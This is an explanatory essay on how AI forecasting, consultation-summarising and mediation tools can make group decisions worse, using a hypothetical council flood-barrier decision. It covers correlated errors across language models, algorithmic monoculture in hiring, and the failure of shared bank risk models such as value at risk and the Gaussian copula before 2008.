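# How AI forecasting and deliberation tools can make group decisions worse

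## What these tools do and what a sound group judgment needs

AI decision tools for groups help a council, company, government department or panel of citizens estimate what will happen, learn what people think, or draft a position that the members can accept. Most recent ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to read documents and write prose. British councils already use them to sort residents' comments, and private investors can use AI agents to trade on the outcome of public events. These tools often improve decisions, but they can also lead a group to a worse decision than it would have reached unaided, for instance because every member adopts the same mistaken forecast or because a summary omits what some people said.

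### From question to decision: a flood barrier

For example, a council in a river city might have to decide whether to build a flood barrier. The existing wall is ageing, but the barrier would use most of the capital budget for several years and close a boatyard. Council officers break the decision into answerable questions: how likely the river is to overtop the wall in the next ten years, whether the barrier would come in on budget, and what residents want.

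The officers put the first two questions to an AI forecasting system, which is a language model with search, prompting and averaging steps around it that outputs the probability of an event. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to retrieve evidence on the question, give the question and evidence to an off-the-shelf model in a structured prompt, and combine several of its answers. The best of these systems now approach the accuracy of skilled human forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), counts only systems whose output can later be scored against the outcome, so a system that wrote an essay on flood risk with no number in it would not qualify. Suppose the officers' system gives a 20% chance of overtopping within ten years.

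The officers might also look at a prediction market, where people buy and sell a contract that pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30p implies a probability of roughly 30%. Software now does some of the trading. In September 2026 the investing app Public let its customers use AI agents on Kalshi, one of the largest such markets. The customer describes a strategy, the agent turns it into fixed rules, and trading starts only after the customer approves them, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, but *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the growth to sport. A contract on one city's river would probably attract few human or AI traders.

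The council then holds a public consultation and receives several thousand written comments, which it can process with a summariser. The British government has built one, Consult, for its own departments. It extracts topics from the responses and displays them in dashboards for policy makers, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's official description. Demand exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026), a notice inviting officials to join the waiting list, gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout across government.

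Last, the council convenes a residents' panel to work out terms on which people could accept a barrier. The panel may use an AI mediator, which reads the members' opinions and writes a summary or a statement meant to speak for the group. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground among people who disagree. The councillors receive the panel's statement along with the forecast, the market price and the consultation summary, and then vote.

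Every stage uses aggregation, meaning any rule that turns many judgments into one. The forecasting system averages its own answers, the market produces a price, the summariser compresses comments into themes, the mediator writes a text, and the councillors count hands.

Camden Council in London followed much of this sequence in its work on adult social care between September 2025 and March 2026. According to the council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 residents answered an open question on an online survey platform. Then 41 members of a representative panel heard experts and ranked possible actions, some 550 residents commented on the emerging results, and 30 panel members returned to agree a list of expectations. The platform also had a feature that predicts how residents would vote on comments they have not seen, and so where consensus lies, but Camden had unresolved technical queries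 about it and left its output out of the analysis. In *We Care* (2026), the paper that took the results to the council's Cabinet, officers credited the turnout to outreach through trusted local groups and said that the council still prefers in-person or hybrid meetings to fully digital ones.

### What "worse" means

A tool makes a decision worse if the same group would have done better without it. The comparison is with the council as it actually works, with hurried officers and half-read comments, not an ideal one. A single bad outcome doesn't show that a decision was bad. If the evidence supported a 2% chance of flooding and the river floods anyway, councillors who chose not to spend money guarding against it may still have decided well.

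Research on people working with AI uses two main comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls it augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), pooled 1,955 results and found augmentation of about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall is a real loss, but often it means only that the AI would have done better alone. In the sense used here, a tool makes things worse only when people do better without it. Results also varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how any single group will do.

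A group can't make the same decision twice without remembering the first time, so experimenters compare similar groups. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes the closest thing to a trial of the barrier case, a pair of three-hour meetings of local residents held in Kirklees, in the north of England, in April 2026. The 14 people in one meeting had no AI assistant, while the 15 in the other had one that drew on national, regional and council documents. Two council climate officers and a university researcher then scored the proposals without knowing which meeting had produced them, and they rated those from the assisted meeting about 37% higher on overall quality.

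The result is striking but fragile. The study compared only one meeting of each kind, with three tables apiece, so a couple of lively or knowledgeable tables could change the whole comparison. The assisted group also wrote fewer proposals, 18 against 24, because consulting the assistant slowed the discussion. Both groups produced proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, and the main difference was that the assisted group had fewer weak ones. A council that plans to fund only the two or three best ideas may therefore gain little from a higher average.

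The Kirklees scores also measure only one way a decision can get better or worse. A decision becomes less accurate when the beliefs behind it move further from the truth, as when the council plans for a 2% flood risk and the evidence supports 20%. It becomes less representative when the group's stated position no longer matches what its members think. If the consultation summary omits the boatyard's tenants, the council has misunderstood its residents even if the barrier is well engineered. Accuracy and representation don't always change together. For example, some residents in the assisted Kirklees meeting rated their own knowledge lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that people might come to discount their lived experience.

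Harmful aims need separate treatment because the tool may work perfectly in these cases. If a majority on the council wants to protect its friends' riverside property by sending the water into a poorer district downstream, a better flood forecast helps it do so. The decision is then better by the council's own standards but worse for the people who get the water.

### The case for building them

Groups often decide badly without these tools. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, points to decades of ignored climate science, slow responses to early COVID-19 warnings and wars that all sides came to regret. It argues that AI could help with the two usual causes of poor decisions. People misjudge what is true or likely, which forecasting systems and fact checkers address, and they fail to reach agreements that would benefit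 them all, which negotiation and verification tools address.

For public bodies, the attraction is more often saving time. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* also reports that the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours the software, which had two chances to match. The tool has a smaller lead on F1, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels that gives a fairer comparison. In the same announcement, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

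Speed matters for democratic reasons too. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite the public consultation that remade the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, which was widely praised but took twenty years. They frame the problem with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, in which broad participation, equal voice and careful deliberation conflict. A referendum sacrifices deliberation, for example, while a citizens' assembly sacrifices broad participation. A mediator that can read thousands of opinions might ease this conflict but cannot remove it, because, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, residents must still find the time to read, write and come back.

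Together with the average gain in *AutoAnalysis*, this makes it reasonable to assume at first that a well-built tool will improve group decisions. Anyone who expects harm has to explain how it would happen, and it helps to know first where a group's advantage comes from.

### Why a group can beat its members

Forecasters commonly grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one with perfect foresight scores 0. Forecasters score better when they are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and also when they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If a river floods one year in a hundred, a forecaster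 who gives a 1% chance of flooding every year is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which year the flood will come.

Now let several people forecast the same event, and take the plain average of their probabilities. An exact identity, which Aitchison and colleagues credit to Krogh and Vedelsby, links the group's error to that of its members:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their forecasts around the average

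In symbols, with forecasts p₁ to pₙ, their average p̄ and outcome y:

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

It follows from writing each member's error as the member's distance from the average plus the average's error, then squaring and taking the mean over members. The cross term vanishes because distances from an average sum to zero.

Suppose three councillors put the chance that the river tops its warning mark this winter at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it does.

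| | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Second councillor | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Third councillor | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.1167 | 0.0267 |

The average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is the members' average squared error of 0.1167 minus the spread of 0.0267. Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average. It can be larger than the best member's, here the third councillor's, but nobody knows before the winter who the best member will be.

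The identity also shows how advice can make the members more accurate on average but the group less accurate. If all three councillors read the same AI forecast and settle on 0.68, their average squared error falls from 0.1167 to 0.1024, so a test of individual accuracy would record an improvement. But the spread falls to zero, and the group's error rises from 0.09 to 0.1024. Disagreement has no value in itself (had they all settled on 0.7, the group's error would have stayed at 0.09), but a tool that removes it must reduce the members' average error by at least as much as it reduces the spread, or the group's error will rise.

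Averaging members' estimates is not enough when they hold different facts. Suppose a lock-keeper knows that a sluice gate jams, a shopkeeper knows that the drains back up, and an engineer knows that the wall has a crack. Each sees a moderate risk, but anyone who knew all three facts would be alarmed. The average of their estimates can never exceed the highest one, so the group needs to pool the facts as well, through discussion or market trading.

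Markets can pool what traders separately know when traders infer information from price changes caused by others' trades, then trade on it themselves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in 1,772 small markets. In each, three AI traders held different parts of the information, which together determined the answer. In the two easier set-ups, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%. The figure was 73% in a harder set-up and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of who knows what. Newer models, tested in April 2026, did better in every set-up except the hardest, where they produced prices near 50% instead of confident mistakes. People showed a similar limit in comparable experiments.

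### What has to hold

A group's advantage therefore rests on conditions, and human committees break them too. What matters for the standard of comparison is whether a tool leaves them in better or worse shape than it found them. In the barrier decision they look like this:

- The members' errors are at least partly independent. If forty councillors all take their flood estimate from one model, their average is little better than the model's single guess.

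- What the members know reaches the group. The lock-keeper has to mention the jammed gate even when a fluent forecast is already on the table.

- The inputs are honest. The comments come from real residents, and nobody has planted text in the documents that the tools read.

- The aggregation is faithful. When English planning authorities tried a summariser called PlanAI, some early reports did not distinguish how many responses each issue had drawn, and officers in Greenwich found comments filed under the wrong policies, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the housing ministry. Officers caught these faults by checking. A councillor who saw only the report could not have told forty objections from one.

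- The forecast leaves the event alone. A published flood warning may lead owners to raise their own walls, which changes the damage that the council was trying to predict. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the field's open problems.

- Trust is in proportion to reliability. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on AI and public knowledge, worries about too little trust as well as too much, and rightly, since a council that ignores a good forecast forgoes the benefit it paid for.

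- The group's aims are acceptable to the people who will live with the result. Everything else can be in order while a council uses an excellent forecast to decide whose homes to flood.

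## Similar models make the same mistakes

Suppose the officers in the river city don't want to base their flood estimate on a single AI forecast of 20%. They get forecasts of 18% and 23% from two more systems, which run on models from rival companies. Reassured by the agreement, the officers tell the council that three sources support the figure. But if all three models were trained on much the same text and lack information about the city's silted-up culverts, all three forecasts will be too low, and the second and third will add little to the first.

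Averaging forecasts does not cancel correlated errors, which tend to fall on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation r between two forecasters' errors is 0 when one forecaster's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly.

### What correlation does to an average

Take n forecasters whose errors all have the same variance V (the average squared distance of an error from its mean), and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances, each equal to V, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rV. Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

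variance of the average = [nV + n(n − 1)rV] / n² = V × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero as more forecasters join, but r does not change. The error variance of the group's average therefore cannot fall below r times that of a single member, however large the group is.

The effective number of forecasters expresses the same thing as a head count. It is how many fully independent forecasters would give an average as accurate as that of the actual, correlated ones. Since m independent forecasters would bring the variance down to V/m, setting the two variances equal gives:

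effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. How much smaller depends heavily on r:

| Forecasters | Effective number at r = 0.2 | Effective number at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
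| Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, an officer who consults thirty systems does hardly better than one who consults three. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every model puts every probability ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high, however many models are averaged.

### Three models and 568 questions

The 0.77 is the average correlation between models' errors that Spiro (2026) measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models that are now well behind the best. Each model received the question with some background, had no search tool, and replied with a single probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get the error, then correlated the errors for each pair of models. The correlation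 was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Some of the questions closed as early as 2019, so the models might have met the answers in training. Spiro therefore set aside 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. The mean correlation among the rest was 0.78, so leaked answers don't explain it. (Spiro gives the effective number for the three models as 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of them.)

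Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The contrast is much less secure than the measurement, because errors can correlate strongly even between two people who have never met. If both answer 50% to every question, their errors are identical, 50 percentage points too high when the event doesn't happen and 50 too low when it does. If each then adds independent random scatter of about ten percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors still correlate at 0.96, because the scatter (variance 0.01) is tiny compared with the variation in outcomes (variance 0.25).

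Errors on yes-or-no questions therefore include the luck of the outcome, which every forecaster shares. Spiro's scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the three models averaged about 0.175. Suppose each model's forecast had been the crowd's forecast plus its own random noise. The models' errors would then share only the crowd's error, and they would correlate at about 0.084/0.175, or roughly 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.77 is well above that, so the models probably resemble one another beyond sharing an outcome. Part of the excess may come from the missing search tool, since even dissimilar forecasters would overlook the same events without access to news.

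The human range needs the same correction, which has not been made. Spiro took the range from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on small crowds of experts and did not measure it on the 568 questions. By the reasoning above, individual Metaculus users might well correlate far above 0.3 with one another on those questions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and apply the same measure to both. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) used suitable data, 181 questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench that have both expert human and model forecasts. Until someone makes that comparison, Spiro's claim that models are three to five times as correlated as people is unproven.

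### Whether the bias had reached people

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. The study took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But it had also moved towards the truth, as crowds do when news comes in, and the models' answers lay in that direction too. After allowing for this, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models, with a margin of error from minus 3% to plus 7%.

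This null result is weak evidence. With 179 questions, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and Spiro estimates that a proper test would need around 500. February 2023 was two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the three models in the study had not yet been released, so nobody could have been copying them. The crowd was also unusually skilled, and Metaculus combines forecasts with a type of median, so a minority copying AI could hardly shift the combined forecast. Experiments that give people AI advice and measure how they use it are better evidence.

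Finally, Spiro grouped the questions by subject and found that the models' biases resembled those the crowd had before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, for example, both put the chance of "yes" about 25 percentage points too high. If models learn errors from what people write, asking one is a poor way to check for a popular misconception. The idea is plausible, but the evidence covers only five subject categories, and the correlation across them (0.87) is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

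### Newer models with search

Comparing forecasts only with each other is one way to avoid the effect of the shared outcome. Aitchison and colleagues did this with newer models. They work at Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasters, so they have practical experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it.

Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, which were settled between May and July 2025. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting. Each used retrieved evidence and made three forecasts per question. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made very similar predictions, while those of Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more.

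The team then scored all 101 permitted combinations of models, with a limit of five forecasts per question. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how much each model mattered, they removed one at a time and found the best combination of the rest. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, and removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

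Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but it contributed most to the pool because no other model could replace it, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini could replace each other. Krogh and Vedelsby's averaging identity predicts that when members are about equally accurate, the one whose forecasts differ most from the rest adds most to the spread.

The result is less certain than it looks. The rules allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so the search could not have chosen five from the best one. A separate test that allowed one model to take all the weight still favoured a blend, which supports the result. But the team picked and scored its combinations on the same 113 questions and reported no margins of error. It considers the ranking of contributions robust and their sizes indicative, though with gaps of a point or two on so few questions, even the ranking might change in a new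 tournament. Similar predictions also don't necessarily mean similar errors, since two excellent forecasters will agree because both are right.

### When models are wrong together

Researchers can test whether models make the same mistakes by taking the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for over 350 models on two public leaderboards. On the smaller leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that would be expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger, with 349 models and mostly ten answers to choose from, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

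Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but models from different companies could also err alike. A Google model and one from the firm Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for a shared developer. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. If this pattern continues, a council that upgrades all its systems may end up with more accurate models whose remaining mistakes are more alike.

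These figures somewhat overstate the resemblance. Strong models mainly miss hard questions, which often have one especially tempting wrong answer that people might choose too. Sometimes the test itself is flawed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, but on six of those the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Still, seven questions out of more than 12,000 can't explain agreement rates of 42% or 60%.

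When models make the same mistakes, a group that takes a majority vote among them can get less accurate answers than it would from the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

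### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Many separate decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, may rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. This is called monoculture, and it raises a different problem from the flood example, where one council wants a single number from several models. The familiar fear is that one flaw will affect all the decision-makers at once, as happened with the risk models that banks shared before 2008. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

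In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms and accepts any offer.

A small case shows how the harm arises. Let there be three candidates, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, a list becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each wrong pair makes a list 2 times less likely from a human evaluator and 2.2 times less likely from the algorithm. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The average value of a firm's hire depends on both firms'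 choices:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 0.619 each, when they could have had 0.621 by keeping their own evaluators. Sharing the algorithm hurts the firm that hires second. If both firms use one list, the second firm must take the second name on it, and any mistake at the top of the list affects both hires. If the firms use independent lists, the second firm can often hire the top candidate on its own list. In this case, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time under the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time under separate evaluators.

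According to the theorem, some level of algorithmic accuracy always produces this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate list. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Plackett–Luce, another standard model, never meets the first, and sharing an algorithm does no harm in that model.

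This trap can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the three-candidate case, both firms use the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best person first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it were less accurate, at least one firm wouldn't use it, and if it were more accurate, both firms would be better off. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also modest: about 4% in one two-firm example, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in a three-firm one. But if a bad hire costs more than it brings in, they can construct cases where the total becomes negative.

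*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that the damage is limited. When firms choose their sources selfishly, the total value of their hires is never less than half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no hire has negative value and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee is weak in practice, since firms together could still lose up to half of the achievable value. A shared bias would also break the second condition. The guarantee then weakens gradually as the bias grows, and the possible loss is unlimited only if rankings can be arbitrarily misleading.

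Kim and colleagues tested the idea on real résumés, with simulated firms that used language models to rank applicants. Of the AI-based methods, the firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

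Applicants can fare badly even when employers gain. In a simpler simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen its quarter independently at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates, but when one model underrates a good candidate, the others will probably do the same.

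### Mixing models

The obvious remedy for correlated errors is to combine models that err differently. Averaging many answers from one model helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 small open models on 529 questions about rough quantities, such as how much coffee a conference drinks, around 350 times each. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's error was shared by all its answers to the same question. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them cut the error by 1.7%.

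Averaging repeated runs helps more when a system's answers vary a lot from run to run. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the forecasting system's Brier score fell sharply as the number of runs averaged rose to five, and slightly further as it rose to fifteen. The formula gives this pattern for a moderate correlation. The first few runs provide most of the benefit, and averaging more runs leaves the error common to all of them.

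Discussion among copies of a model is a misleading check on their answers, because it increases agreement with little effect on accuracy. After three rounds of debate among copies, Fortuna and Bertalanič found 93% less disagreement but essentially the same shared error. An officer who watched five agents converge on one flood estimate could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. Forcing the copies to disagree didn't help either. Raising the setting that makes a model's answers more random increased their spread fourfold but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Discussion may be more useful among different models. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, it improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

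Whether combining models beats choosing the best one depends on how unequal they are. Let the better of two forecasters have errors of typical size 1 and the other errors of typical size k, with correlation r. Their plain average has an error variance of (1 + k² + 2rk)/4, which is below the better forecaster's own variance of 1 only if

k < √(r² + 3) − r

If two forecasters' errors correlate at r = 0.2, the weaker forecaster's errors can be up to 54% larger than the better one's before the average of their forecasts becomes worse than the better forecast alone. At r = 0.77, the limit falls to 13%. Giving the weaker forecaster less weight raises the limit, but the group then has to know in advance which forecaster is weaker and by how much.

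That arithmetic helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. Variety helped when Aitchison and colleagues used five models within a few points of each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew on models of very unequal accuracy. When they mixed five of similar accuracy, error fell by 6.6% relative to the same models working separately, but none of their 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the single most accurate model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament of predictions about new ventures in which every combination, including a team of the top three models, did worse than the best model alone. So did a pairing of the best human expert with the best model.

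Comparisons with the best model make it look slightly better than it is, because the researchers identified it after seeing the answers. A council choosing today has only past scores to judge by, and combining models protects it against a bad choice. It therefore makes sense to combine a few models with similarly good records, and to pick them by checking whether they got the same past questions wrong. Xu and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the systems' evidence overlaps. Three models that have all read the same consultant's report on the river may repeat its mistakes. A gauge reading or a call to the lock-keeper could add more information than a fourth model.

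### One good model or a varied crowd

Variety is worth having only if it comes with some accuracy, and defenders of a shared model can fairly say that one excellent forecast beats the average of many poor ones. The variance formula shows when they are right. Leaving constant bias aside, a model with error variance S beats the average of n people, each with error variance V, when

S < V × [r + (1 − r)/n]

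Suppose the model's error variance is half that of a typical councillor. If the councillors' errors correlate at 0.2, the average of any three councillors' forecasts is more accurate than the model's. If their errors correlate at 0.6, perhaps because they all read the same local paper and attended the same briefing, the model is more accurate than their average however many councillors there are. The case for relying on a group of people therefore depends on their errors being fairly independent, which they aren't in many committees.

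On Spiro's questions, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084, far better than the best model's 0.161 (lower is better). But the crowd was made up of practised forecasters, and the models were old ones that couldn't search. Today's best systems come close to skilled forecasters. A good AI forecasting system will probably often beat an ordinary committee with little record of forecasting, and such a committee would be unwise to refuse it for the sake of variety. If the members write down their own estimates before seeing the model's forecast, the committee can average it in with them and keep whatever independence they have.

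When many bodies use the same model, the risk that they all fail together matters as well as their average accuracy. Suppose ten towns along the river each have a 10% chance of building their flood wall too low. If their errors are independent, in a typical flood one town is in trouble and the other nine can lend it pumps and beds. If all ten relied on one model, the average number of failures would still be one, but there would be a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of ten at once. No single council would notice the difference by checking the accuracy of its own past forecasts.

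## Risk models before the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, the world's largest banks held different investments but estimated their risks with similar methods and data, so when the methods failed, they failed for many banks at once. The two best-known methods were value at risk, which estimates how much a bank might lose on a bad day, and the Gaussian copula, which estimates how likely borrowers are to default together.

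### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a set share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. Banks estimate VaR from past prices. In the simplest method, an analyst works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 days and takes the tenth-worst result. This single number covers shares, bonds and currencies, and a manager can easily turn it into a limit on what traders may hold. By 2000, international banking rules also used VaR to set the capital that banks needed against trading losses.

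VaR marks the loss at which the worst 1% of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days are. The economist Danielsson pointed out in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000) that a VaR of 1 million is compatible with a worst loss of 1.1 million or of 100 million. Traders can exploit this. Suppose a contract earns $10,000 on most days but loses $10 million on one day in 200. The bank loses about $40,000 a day on average, but the contract's 99% VaR shows no loss because the $10 million loss happens on fewer than 1% of days. Danielsson describes a similar trick with options that lowers a bank's reported VaR but also reduces its expected profit and makes its worst losses larger.

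The estimates were also unreliable by their own standard. Danielsson tested common models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each series during the 1990s. One widely used type of model, which reacts strongly to recent price swings, did worst. Depending on the asset and how much past data the forecast used, losses exceeded its 99% VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have. Danielsson accepts that a skilled risk manager can build a better model for a particular portfolio than these off-the-shelf ones, but a bank that has to add up all its positions for a regulator is more likely to use a standard model.

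Regulators wanted a ten-day figure, but a year of data contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, far too few to estimate a one-in-a-hundred event. Most banks therefore multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.2. That rule is correct only if daily returns are independent and all follow the same bell curve, which they don't. Danielsson judged that a one-day VaR of $1 million could equally plausibly mean a ten-day VaR of $1.5 million or $6 million. The rule would give $3.2 million, which is too precise for a quantity known only to within a factor of four.

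### The Gaussian copula and five mortgages

A lender may have a fair idea of each borrower's chance of default but not know how likely it is that many will default together. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Given each borrower's chance of defaulting by a certain date, it returns the chance that they all do. The Gaussian copula does this using the bell curve and a set of correlations.

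This model developed in stages, though people often credit it to David Li, a bank modeller with actuarial training. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, traced its history through documents and 114 interviews with people in the market. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, built the first version in finance between 1987 and 1991, and J.P. Morgan's CreditMetrics software spread the approach from 1997. Both could estimate whether companies would default within a given period, but not when. Actuaries had used copulas to price annuities for married couples, because one spouse's death can raise the other's chance of dying. In papers from 1999 and 2000, Li treated a company's default like a death and extended the model to the timing of defaults.

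In the simplest version, every borrower gets a score with a shared part, which stands for the state of the economy, and a private part, which stands for the borrower's own luck:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Each part is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then follows the same bell curve, and any two borrowers' scores have correlation ρ. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which is −1.645 for a 5% chance of default. In any given state of the economy, defaults depend only on each borrower's private luck, so the chance that five identical borrowers all default is one borrower's chance in that state raised to the fifth power. Averaging this over all states of the economy gives the overall chance that all five default.

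| Correlation of scores (ρ) | All five fail, if each has a 5% chance | All five fail, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |

If five mortgages each have a 5% chance of failing, all five will fail once in 3.2 million cases when the failures are independent, and once in 20 when they are perfectly correlated. The average number of failures is 0.25 in both cases, because correlation changes only how likely the mortgages are to fail together.

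Suppose a bank sells a security that pays in full unless all five mortgages fail. The security is almost perfectly safe if the mortgages are independent, but as risky as a single mortgage if they are perfectly linked. The risk also depends on each mortgage's chance of default, and errors in the default chance and the correlation compound. An analyst who assumes a default chance of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, when the true values are 10% and 0.6, will underestimate the chance that all five fail by a factor of about 46.

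### From calm data to forced sales

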